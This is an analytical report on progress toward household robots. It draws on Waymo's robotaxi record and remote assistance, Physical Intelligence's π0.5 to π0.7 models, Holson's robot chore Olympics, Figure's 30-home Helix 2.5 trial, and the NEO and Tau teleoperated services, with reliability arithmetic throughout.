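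Other companies give their staff more control. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. The report also disputes the assurance that the software will ignore bad advice. Federal investigators found that after an agent supplied incorrect information, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

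None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often staff intervene, but the California filings include some of this data. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which remote staff helped a Waymo car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. A Waymo car therefore travels about 200 miles between these stops, but about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes. It can be far safer than a human driver even if it is much less able to finish every journey without help.

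That distinction also applies to other robots. A robot that stops safely and waits for advice can provide a useful service long before it can handle every situation, if such stops are rare.

### Maps, weather and rare events

Waymo's cars carry passengers only inside areas that the company has prepared. In a new city, employees first drive the cars to map the streets, then supervise tests from behind the wheel. This preparation hasn't stopped Waymo from expanding. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions to five service areas within a single week. But the need for preparation means the service grows district by district, whereas a person with a driving licence can drive in an unfamiliar town the day they arrive.

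The safety record includes little driving in snow, because the five cities it covers get very little. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, so there should soon be some evidence from a snowy winter. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering streets flooded by rain, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its cars have also shut down during a power cut in San Francisco and driven past school buses that had their red lights flashing.

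Freeway roadworks have been the hardest of these problems to fix. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026. It then recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its vehicles had driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another moved to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

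California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market but continued to operate on ordinary streets. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the company as saying that incidents at roadworks caused no injuries or collisions.

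The three cars at Burlingame also illustrate a risk of any large fleet of robots. One person's misreading of a road sign affects one car, but thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. A successful correction also improves all of them at once.

### Years from demonstration to service

The interval depends on which event counts as the first convincing demonstration:

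| Demonstration | Years to public rides with no driver, in one area (2020) | Years to 500,000 paid rides a week, in 15 cities (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles finish a desert race, 2005 | 15 | 21 |
| Vehicles drive in staged city traffic, 2007 | 13 | 19 |
| A passenger rides alone on public roads, 2015 | 5 | 11 |

The 2007 race is the fairest starting point, because it tested most of the task but under artificial conditions. A driverless service opened to the public 13 years after the race and reached 15 cities after 19. It took nearly 16 years to reach the first 10,000 rides a week, but only about three more for that number to grow fifty-fold. Anyone judging the technology by its sales in 2022 would have badly underestimated it.

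Household robots in 2026 can complete a little over half of a set of chores in unfamiliar homes. If that matches the progress of driverless cars at the 2007 race, the same intervals would bring a paid robot service that works unaided in one area by 2039, and service in about 15 cities by 2045. If it matches only their progress at the 2005 desert race, service in about 15 cities would come in 2047, just outside the forecast period. Even then, most homes would not have a robot.

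These dates come from one technology and one successful company. General Motors, which helped win the 2007 race, stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. A forecast based on Waymo alone leaves out the possibility that a product never gets as far as Waymo's.

### Differences between cars and household robots

Household robots have two advantages over driverless cars. Their mistakes are usually less dangerous, since they are more likely to break a plate than kill a pedestrian. Companies can therefore sell them with much higher failure rates and learn from their use, although a heavy robot could still fall on a child or start a fire. It is also safer for a robot to freeze in a kitchen and wait ten minutes for advice than for a car to freeze on a freeway, where it may cause a crash.

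Learning methods have improved as well. Engineers in 2007 wrote much of their cars' behaviour by hand, and neural networks began to improve rapidly at recognising images only after 2012. The wait therefore lasted 13 years partly because car developers at first lacked tools that developers of household robots already have.

Housework is harder than driving, however, because most of it requires contact with objects, which driving avoids. Carmakers produced reliable vehicles by the million before anyone automated them, but no equally reliable, mass-produced robot hand exists. Driving data is also easier to collect than recordings of robots at work, since a car with sensors can record what its human driver does on an ordinary journey.

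Preparation also costs more per customer in homes than on roads, because a map of a flat serves only one household, whereas all the passengers who travel along a street share its map. Kitchens also lack the lane markings, standard signs and common rules that roads have.

Driverless cars differ from general-purpose household robots most in the number of tasks they must learn. Waymo's long effort produced a machine that drives, and extending it from city streets to freeways, with the same kind of car and the same basic job, took another five years after the public launch in Phoenix. A year later, roadworks had forced the cars off the freeways again. If each household chore needed a comparable effort, no general-purpose robot would arrive by 2046. The car's timetable is therefore a reasonable guide to automating one chore, such as laundry, but it applies to housework as a whole only if skill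 at one chore transfers easily to the next.

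## Physical Intelligence's robots in homes they had not seen

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has published unusually detailed experiments on how well robots' skills transfer to new homes and new chores. Most of its robots have two arms with two-fingered grippers, and some move on wheels.

In April 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. π∗0.6, released in November 2025, became faster and more reliable through practice. With π0.7, released in April 2026, robots attempted some tasks for which the company had collected no robot data.

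### From camera images to movements

All three are vision-language-action models. Each starts as a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from pictures and text on the web to answer questions about images. That network can tell a colander from a saucepan, but it can't control a robot arm. Physical Intelligence trains it further on recordings of robots and adds a smaller network, the "action expert", which produces movements. The newest model, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), has about 4 billion adjustable numbers in the vision-language part and 860 million in the action expert.

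Suppose someone tells the robot to clean a bedroom. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Cameras on the robot's body and wrists take pictures of the room, and sensors measure the angles of its joints.
2. The model turns "clean the bedroom" into a smaller subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", which it writes out as text.
3. From the images, the joint angles and the subtask, the action expert produces a "chunk" of 50 movement commands.
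4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then uses fresh images to produce a new chunk.

Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second. On these robots, a chunk covers one second of movement, and π0.7 replaces it after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, and the robot keeps moving while this happens. If the pillow slips, the next images show it, and the next chunk can correct for it. The subtask changes less often. π0.7 can also use images from the previous few seconds, which helps when the robot has to keep track of what it has already done.

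Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, express the choice of subtask and the choice of movements as a product of two probabilities. In simplified notation:

p(a, s | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, s)

Here o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the person's instruction, s is the subtask and a is the chunk of movements. The movements depend on the subtask but not directly on the instruction, so if the subtask is badly chosen, the robot does the wrong thing even if it moves well. These subtasks are not goals the robot sets for itself.

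### Turning noise into movement

Demonstrators do the same job in different ways. One picks up a mug by the handle and another by the rim. If a model learned the average of the two movements, its gripper might close on the air in between. The action expert avoids this with flow matching, which turns random numbers into one plausible movement in a few steps.

For each training example, the program takes a recorded chunk of movements a and some random noise ω, and mixes them:

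a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the recorded movement. The action expert, written f, receives the mixture along with the robot's observations and the instruction. It has to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the real movement. Training adjusts f to make the average squared error as small as possible:

minimise E ‖(ω − a) − f(a_τ, o, ℓ)‖²

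When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to compare with. The action expert starts from fresh noise, predicts the difference, subtracts a fraction of it and repeats. π0.5 does this ten times for each chunk, and π0.7 five times.

Suppose the right movement a for a single joint is +2 degrees and the noise ω is −1. The difference ω − a is −3. If the model predicts this difference perfectly, each of ten steps subtracts a tenth of it, which adds 0.3, and the value rises from −1 to 2. On a mobile robot, π0.5 does this for 18 or 19 numbers at each of 50 moments, or at least 900 numbers at once. Depending on the noise, the result may be a grip on the handle or a grip on the rim, but a well-trained model seldom produces a mixture of the two.

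Flow matching suits fast control but is slow to train. Black and colleagues therefore train the model in two phases. In the first, they convert movements into discrete symbols, which the model learns to predict as it does words. They add the action expert in the second.

### π0.5 and new places

Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in around 100 homes. These were the most relevant data for π0.5, but 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training came from other sources, including recordings of arms fixed to tables in other homes and of many kinds of robot in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web. People had also labelled the robot recordings with subtasks.

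The main test took place in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put things away in a drawer and drop clothes into a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently. In further tests in mock kitchens and bedrooms, the robots also had to make a bed. All four tasks were in the training data, so the tests measured transfer to new places and objects, not to new tasks.

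The scores also give partial credit. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50%, so a high score doesn't show how often the robot finished the job. The small number of attempts adds uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in nine out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

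In a separate experiment that is more informative about the forecast, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, keeping the amount of data the same so that only its variety changed. Performance in the mock homes generally improved with the number of places. On the four tasks tested, the version trained on 104 places did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes, so with that much variety the robot gained little from recordings of the particular home it had to tidy.

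That result depended on the other data. A version that learned only from the wheeled robots in the 104 places did much worse. Black and colleagues also removed the other sources from the training mixture to find out what each contributed:

| Data removed | What the model lost |
|---|---|
| Fixed arms in many homes | Significantly worse at the household tasks and at picking the object named |
| Robots in laboratories | Significantly worse at both |
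| Both of these | Worse still |
| Pictures and text from the web | No significant loss on the household tasks overall, but worse with unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing subtasks |
| Step-by-step verbal instructions from people | Significantly worse at choosing subtasks |

The unfamiliar objects included a funnel, a pill bottle and a pair of safety goggles. Web data probably helped the robot recognise them, while it learned how to handle objects in general from the other robots' data. This eases the shortage of robot data somewhat, because a company can get training data for home robots from cheap arms clamped to a table and from pictures that cost almost nothing.

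For the verbal instructions, people told a robot which subtask to do next. These instructions made up about 11% of the examples for choosing subtasks on the wheeled robots, but the model needed them. When GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, chose the subtasks instead, the robot did worse than with any of the alternatives. But newer general models have since outscored specialised ones on some robot tests.

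π0.5 still made mistakes that a person would find odd. Unfamiliar drawer handles defeated it, its own arm sometimes hid the spill that it was wiping, and it might open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

### π∗0.6 and practice

A robot that only imitates people cannot become better than its demonstrators. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement learning. Their robots attempted a task hundreds of times, and a person recorded whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator took over by teleoperation to correct an error.

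A second network, the value function, learned to estimate how far each attempt was from success. Every time step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the value V at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. The program then calculates the "advantage" of what the robot did over the next 50 steps:

A = −50 + V(after) − V(before)

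Suppose the value function estimates that a half-folded shirt needs another 1,000 steps. If it needs only 900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot has saved 50 steps. If the robot drops the shirt and now needs 1,100 steps, the advantage is −150. (The real system rescales these values.)

The program adds "Advantage: positive" to examples above a chosen threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. It labels every human correction positive. The model trains on all the examples. During later attempts it receives the positive label, which steers it towards the better movements. For most tasks, the threshold made about 40% of the practice data positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, it made only about 10% positive, which favoured speed.

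Each task had a time limit, and an attempt that ran over it counted as a failure. "Output" in the table means successes per hour:

| Task | Time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Over 90% success, output up by about 50% |
| Fold varied laundry (measured on a button-up shirt) | 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Under 90% success, output more than doubled |
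| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Over 90% success, output more than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, output doubled |

Failures on the espresso and varied laundry tasks fell by about half. In long runs by Amin and colleagues, one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. At one drink every 200 seconds, the espresso robot would make 234 drinks in 13 hours, and a 10% failure rate would spoil about 23 of them. That may be tolerable in an office with somebody nearby to clean up, but a café would probably want fewer failures.

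Practice can also remove a particular fault. In one experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up. The shirt started flat, in a position from which the earlier model often got the fold wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to trial and error without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement the robot achieved unaided.

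People still had to judge the attempts and put everything back afterwards. The practice also produced a separate version of the model for each task, so the version that made coffee could not do the laundry. Several hundred attempts per chore is practical for a business that makes the same drink all day, but a household with a hundred different chores would need skills that robots elsewhere had already practised.

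### π0.7 and unfamiliar tasks

π0.7 combines these skills in one model. Ai and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, on videos of people doing chores, and on the attempts of earlier models, including π∗0.6's practice and many failures. Such a mixture would normally teach a robot to fold shirts with average skill. They therefore labelled the recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5, the time taken and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt always asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast time.

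To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed. They trained eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Adding worse recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels it continued to improve. This matters for the supply of data because robots at work will produce far more mediocre recordings than excellent ones.

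The prompt can also include "subgoal images" from a separate image generator. These depict what the cameras should show once the robot has made some progress, for example with the gripper around the fridge handle. They contain details that the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as where to hold the handle. The system generates a new set at least every four seconds. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, in addition to the one that runs the robot, so controlling a household machine this way would be expensive today.

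On laundry, espresso and boxes, the single model performed about as well as the separate versions of π∗0.6, with higher output on varied laundry and boxes. It also took the old bag out of a kitchen bin, fitted a new one and returned the bin to its cupboard. When Rivière and Denain graded the task in February 2026, they found no robot that could take the bag out of an indoor bin. The new result deserves some caution because the score gives partial credit and the robot only has to leave the full bag on the kitchen floor.

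Other tests measured transfer more directly by giving the robots sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from training. π0.7 followed far more of these instructions correctly than π0.5 had. It was also better at following instructions that contradicted its training. In its training recordings of table clearing, dishes always went into one bin and rubbish into another. When someone asked for the reverse, earlier models tended to sort the items in the usual way, but π0.7 could put the plates in the rubbish bin. A robot must be able to depart from its training in this way to follow one family's unusual rules.

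The robot did some short tasks on request, including pressing down the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a cooker, even though nobody had collected robot data for them. Requests for longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, failed because these tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes. So a person coached the robot aloud, telling it to open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato and so on. Ai and colleagues then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, after which the robot cooked the sweet potato about as well without a coach as with one. They did the same for toasting a bagel.

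If coaching works widely, a family could teach a robot a new chore by talking to it, without anyone steering its arms. But the coaching in these experiments relied on physical skills the robot already had, so spoken instructions would not help a robot that had never learned to pull out a drawer.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether a skill could move from one robot to another. The company had collected most of its laundry recordings on small, light arms. It had no recordings of folding on its pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, though π0.7's training did include other tasks on them. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. People operating the small arms had often tilted the gripper, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms.

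For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with this one. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, which isn't possible with exactly 30 attempts, so the researchers probably dropped or repeated a few. The operators earned slightly more partial credit than π0.7, 90.9% against 85.6%.

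The robot matched the expert operators' first attempts, which is impressive, but the operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice, and a person folding the shirt by hand would rarely fail. Each shirt also started flat on the table, so neither the robot nor the operators had to untangle it.

Ai and colleagues put π0.7's success rate at over 90% for many familiar tasks and at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. At those lower rates, a robot given three unfamiliar tasks would complete all three only 22–51% of the time.

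Ai and colleagues can't be sure the tasks were unfamiliar, because the training data are so large that they may contain similar actions under another label. Robots from other laboratories had handled appliances like the air fryer, and so had people in the training videos. Ai and colleagues argue that recombining known skills is exactly what general ability requires. That is a reasonable view for cooking a sweet potato, since a new kitchen task rarely needs a completely new movement. But it doesn't establish how well the robot would do a job whose movements its training hardly covers, such as plumbing.

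Varied training data helped π0.7. Removing the 20% of robot data with the greatest variety of tasks made the model much worse at short unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random 20% did far less harm. A company that wants a general robot should therefore record many different tasks, even if that leaves fewer recordings of each.

### Benjie Holson's Olympics

Physical Intelligence chose the tasks for these experiments, so it could have picked ones that suited its robots. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set a more independent test. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) listed fifteen chores, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. Holson demonstrated the chores himself.

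Holson thought so many videos showed robots folding laundry because the task happened to suit learning by demonstration. Robots trained this way generally could not feel forces at the wrist or touch at the fingertips. They did little with their fingers except open and close them, and he guessed that they were accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. These limits don't prevent a robot from folding a T-shirt, so he picked chores where he thought they would matter.

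| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold | Physical Intelligence's results by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door | Gold |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt | Bronze and silver |
| Tools | Clean a window | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Use a key | All three |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange | Silver, and the orange only with a tool |
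| Wet work | Wipe a counter | Wash peanut butter off the gripper | Wash a greasy pan | All three |

A pull door that closes by itself is hard because the robot has to hold it open while driving through. Using the key requires the robot to turn a small object in its hand, line it up precisely and then apply force. Holson guessed that the dress shirt task was three to ten years away because buttons are difficult and the robot needs a strong hand that is small enough to fit inside a sleeve.

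He had expected the hardest chores to take a year or a year and a half, but Physical Intelligence did most of the list in about three months. According to its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company adjusted its latest model, based on π0.6, separately for each chore, using under nine hours of data for most. The sock took about eight hours of data. The dress shirt was impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

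Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months* (2026) credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 chores. In its own account, the company counts ten as successes. The eleventh appears to be peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool although the rules forbade tools.

The average success rate was 52%, and the robots completed an average of 72% of each task. A robot can win a medal without being reliable, because Holson asked for only a single uncut video, at normal speed, of the robot working by itself and taking no more than ten times as long as he did. At a 52% success rate, five attempts have about a 97% chance of producing at least one success to film. The company didn't try to maximise reliability, and π∗0.6's results suggest that practice would have raised it.

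### Dexterity and transfer

The results are strong evidence about dexterity. An outsider chose the chores because he thought existing methods would fail at them, and one robot design with plain grippers managed most of them. Even a success rate of one in two shows that the hardware can do the job.

The robots also had no force sensors, which surprised Holson. He told Scientific American that cameras on the wrists can reveal forces indirectly. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the images show the knife pressing into the bread and the rubber on the gripper bending as it squeezes. This weakens Rodney Brooks's argument that robots need a sense of touch to become dexterous, at least for chores of this difficulty.

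In April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era beat Physical Intelligence's times for the orange, the key and the sock, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It peeled the orange 35% faster and without a tool. The article seems to rest on the company's own announcement, but if it is right, a robot did one of the two gold chores that Physical Intelligence's gripper could not do, about seven months after Holson set the chore.

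The same results are weak evidence about transfer. The company collected new demonstrations of every chore before attempting it, so no robot did a chore that was new to it. Some set-ups were also easier than Holson's. He wanted the keys dropped into the robot's hand, for example, but this robot picked its key up from a table. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

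General experience of handling objects did make it possible for the robots to learn a difficult chore from a day or two of demonstrations. When Physical Intelligence gave the same demonstrations to an ordinary vision-language model that had never trained on robot data, that model completed none of the chores and averaged 9% of the steps. Earlier experience therefore greatly reduces the training needed, but the robots still need demonstrations of a difficult chore before they can do it on request.

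The cost of the remaining step depends on whether demonstrations from a few places can teach a robot to work everywhere. Suppose a household robot must learn 200 chores. If nine hours of demonstrations per chore were enough for all homes, the total would be 1,800 hours, about one person's working year. If every home needed its own demonstrations, each customer would have to pay for that year of work, and almost nobody would buy the robot.

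Holson's own estimate falls between these extremes. He thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would mean 900 hours per chore and 180,000 hours for all 200, or about 100 people working for a year. A well-funded company could afford that. The estimate may even be too high, because π0.5 used 400 hours of wheeled-robot recordings, plus other data, to learn four chores well enough to try them in strangers' homes. But the estimate is only a rule of thumb, and it covers the data needed to make a robot work in more places, not to make it fail less often.

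Because of these results, Holson has shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, which means 2032 at the earliest. He expects work on reliability and safety to take most of that time.

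## Figure's trial in thirty homes and the robots sold for housework

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes and gave it partial credit for unfinished chores. In September 2026 Figure ran a larger trial with stricter scoring. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoids, controlled by a new model called Helix 2.5, to make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms. The robots completed the whole chore in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

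### How the trial worked

Figure called the trial "zero-shot". *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account by 박정환 (2026), explains that Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes, and that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the data it used to teach the chores. But Figure had taught the robots all three chores with data from other places. It used a separate version of the model for each chore and kept that version the same in every home. Only the places and objects were new, as in π0.5's household tests.

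Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put down the towels without straightening them, or messed up the bed. Figure set the scoring rules in advance, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). An attempt failed if the robot ran out of time, left any part of the chore undone or needed a person to step in for safety. Figure ran the same test on a second set of models that had learned the chores from the same data but without earlier training.

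| Chore | Whole-task success | Time limit | With earlier training | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded, with corners within an inch of each other, and put in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
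| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last rate as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. With this many attempts, the 56% could be off by chance by about five percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home resemble each other.

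These totals include every kind of failure, whether the robot left one toy under the sofa or a person had to stop it, so they don't show how many of the 183 failures were dangerous.

Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video from the homes. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the video can't show them all at normal speed. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a tidying clip in which a person hands the robot the basket and the job takes about a minute and a half. The robot misses its first grasp of the last item and tries again from another angle. It takes more than five minutes to fold four towels, which is within the time limit but much slower than a person.

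The homes were real, but they may have been easier for a robot than most. In *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet GeekPark (极客公园) thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. A rented home without its residents has no unopened post on the bed or people walking through the room.

### Learning from videos of people

The earlier training used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. When Figure published *Introducing Index*, contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos and Figure had paid them $15 million. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, more than 86,000 people a week now take part, filming with phones and wearable cameras. Together they add about 35 minutes of video every second, as much as 2,100 people filming around the clock.

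None of the tested chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index, but that can still be a lot of video. At the current rate, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be over 950 hours, more than twice the length of the wheeled-robot recordings used to train π0.5.

The trial's most important result is the rise from 8% to 56% shown in the table. Both sets of models had the same design and the same data about the chores, so the rise came from the videos. Figure can buy these videos in bulk from people with phones and use them in place of scarce robot recordings.

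Figure also measured how the benefit grows with the amount of video. It trained four models on nested portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. The models' error in predicting movements fell with each doubling. Figure used the smaller models to forecast the largest model's error before training it, and the forecast was off by only 0.54% of the total change. Such forecasts can help a company decide whether to pay for more data. But prediction error is not the same as success at chores, and we can't tell from the experiment how many more doublings would raise the success rate from 56% to 99%.

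Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the robot-control company Synapticon, drew the opposite conclusion from the trial. In a post that GeekPark quotes, he said a 44% failure rate proves that imitation learning doesn't generalise, because a system that generalises works in a new place every time. His definition doesn't distinguish between a robot that fails because the home is unfamiliar and one that isn't yet reliable at the chore anywhere.

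Another of Figure's comparisons suggests that the second problem is now the larger one. *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's previous model, Helix 02, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run, but that model depended on data from the place where it would work. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5, working in unfamiliar homes and with half as much data about the chore, matched the success rate of a Helix 02 version trained for the same chore in the test location. If home-specific training gave no advantage, the unfamiliar homes probably weren't the main cause of the failures.

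### From single steps to whole chores

Small failure rates add up over a long chore. If a chore has twelve independent steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes the whole chore about 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

To complete 90% of twelve-step chores, a robot must succeed at each step 99.13% of the time (0.90^(1/12)), which is about one failure in 114 steps. To complete 99%, it must succeed 99.92% of the time, which is about one failure in 1,200 steps. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps fails once in 20, so its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of about 60 to complete 99% of chores.

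The same arithmetic explains why tidying had the lowest score in Figure's trial. If every toy was equally hard, a 40% success rate with 14 toys implies about 94% per toy. The same method gives about 89% per towel and about 91% per pillow or duvet corner. Toys may well have been the easiest items to handle, but there were more of them.

Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company's ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 points out that each of those attempts involved one garment, while Figure's robots had to fold four towels. Sunday's rate would give about 96% for four garments in a row, compared with Figure's 62% for four towels, although folding garments and folding towels are different tasks.

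Recovery changes the calculation, because a failed step no longer has to end the chore. If a step succeeds with probability p and the robot puts right a share r of its failures, the effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. For the twelve-step chore with p at 95%:

| Share of failed steps the robot puts right | Effective success per step | Whole chore completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 54% |
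| Half | 97.5% | 74% |
| 80% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 97% |
| 98.3% | 99.92% | 99% |

So a robot that still fumbles one step in 20 could be dependable if it almost always noticed and fixed the problem. People also drop socks and pick them up again. Helix 2.5 has some of this ability. It stepped back when it was badly placed and walked round a bed to correct a fold. Figure considers such recoveries one of the main benefits of the videos, and the 56% already includes them.

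Retrying only works if the robot notices the error, and if the toy is out of reach under the sofa, the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Some errors are also permanent. If one in five failed steps breaks something, the robot can complete the twelve-step chore at most 89% of the time, even if it recovers from all the other failures.

### What households can buy or hire

Figure does not sell its robot to households. The best-known humanoid on sale to them is NEO, made by 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X began taking pre-orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month.

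SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how NEO is supposed to work. The owner schedules chores such as folding laundry and tidying shelves, and the robot does the ones it can already do by itself. For the first owners, those will be only basic tasks, and 1X will block cooking. For something more difficult, such as preparing the house for dinner guests, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States. The employee sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body using a virtual-reality headset.

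The employee can't connect without the owner's permission, and lights on the robot's head change colour during a session. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but letters on the table remain visible. Owners can also declare a room off limits, such as the bathroom, but the robot then never enters it, so they have to clean it themselves.

NEO's "basic" autonomy isn't quantified, so a buyer can't work out what share of a week's housework it would do unaided. In one early test by a journalist, a person steered every movement, and NEO still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment. It also nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Because a person was in control, better AI alone would not have fixed the slowness, which was partly due to the robot's body and the remote controls.

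1X has since given NEO hands with touch sensors and better force control. But Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that a robot with good hands still needs reliable autonomy to do everyday chores.

The first deliveries of 1X's NEO were due in 2026, and customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. In early October, Market Business News still described American deliveries as a company plan. In November, SMARTmania reported that 1X's Californian factory was producing robots, but it referred to the first owners in the future tense. There is therefore no record yet of how NEO performs in ordinary homes.

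Households in San Francisco can hire a robot cleaner from Tau Robotics instead of buying one. People steer the robots remotely while the company gathers data. The robots do paid housework in real homes, but their operators decide what to pick up and how.

A person steering a robot is occupied for as long as the chore lasts. At two minutes a garment, a basket of 20 would take an operator 40 minutes, longer than most people would need to fold it by hand. Waymo's remote staff save far more labour because they give only occasional advice, so one agent can serve 43 cars. Remote housework could still make sense where operators' wages are much lower than local cleaners', or for customers who can't do the work themselves.

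The recordings may be worth more to the companies than the cleaning. If 1,000 NEO owners each booked one hour a week and agreed to share the data, 1X would collect 1,000 hours of robot recordings a week from lived-in homes. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, describes this as a kind of social contract, in which early buyers supply the data that the robot needs to improve. 1X says NEO also works for owners who refuse. If the data does improve the robot, the operators' share of the work should shrink. A published figure for that share, updated every few months, would be among the best evidence for or against household robots arriving soon.

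### Children, months of use and untrained chores

Dropping toys, towels or pillows does no harm, and squeezing them too hard rarely does. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists the children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances that a product would have to cope with in daily use. The stumble at the dishwasher would have been much more serious with a toddler beside the robot.

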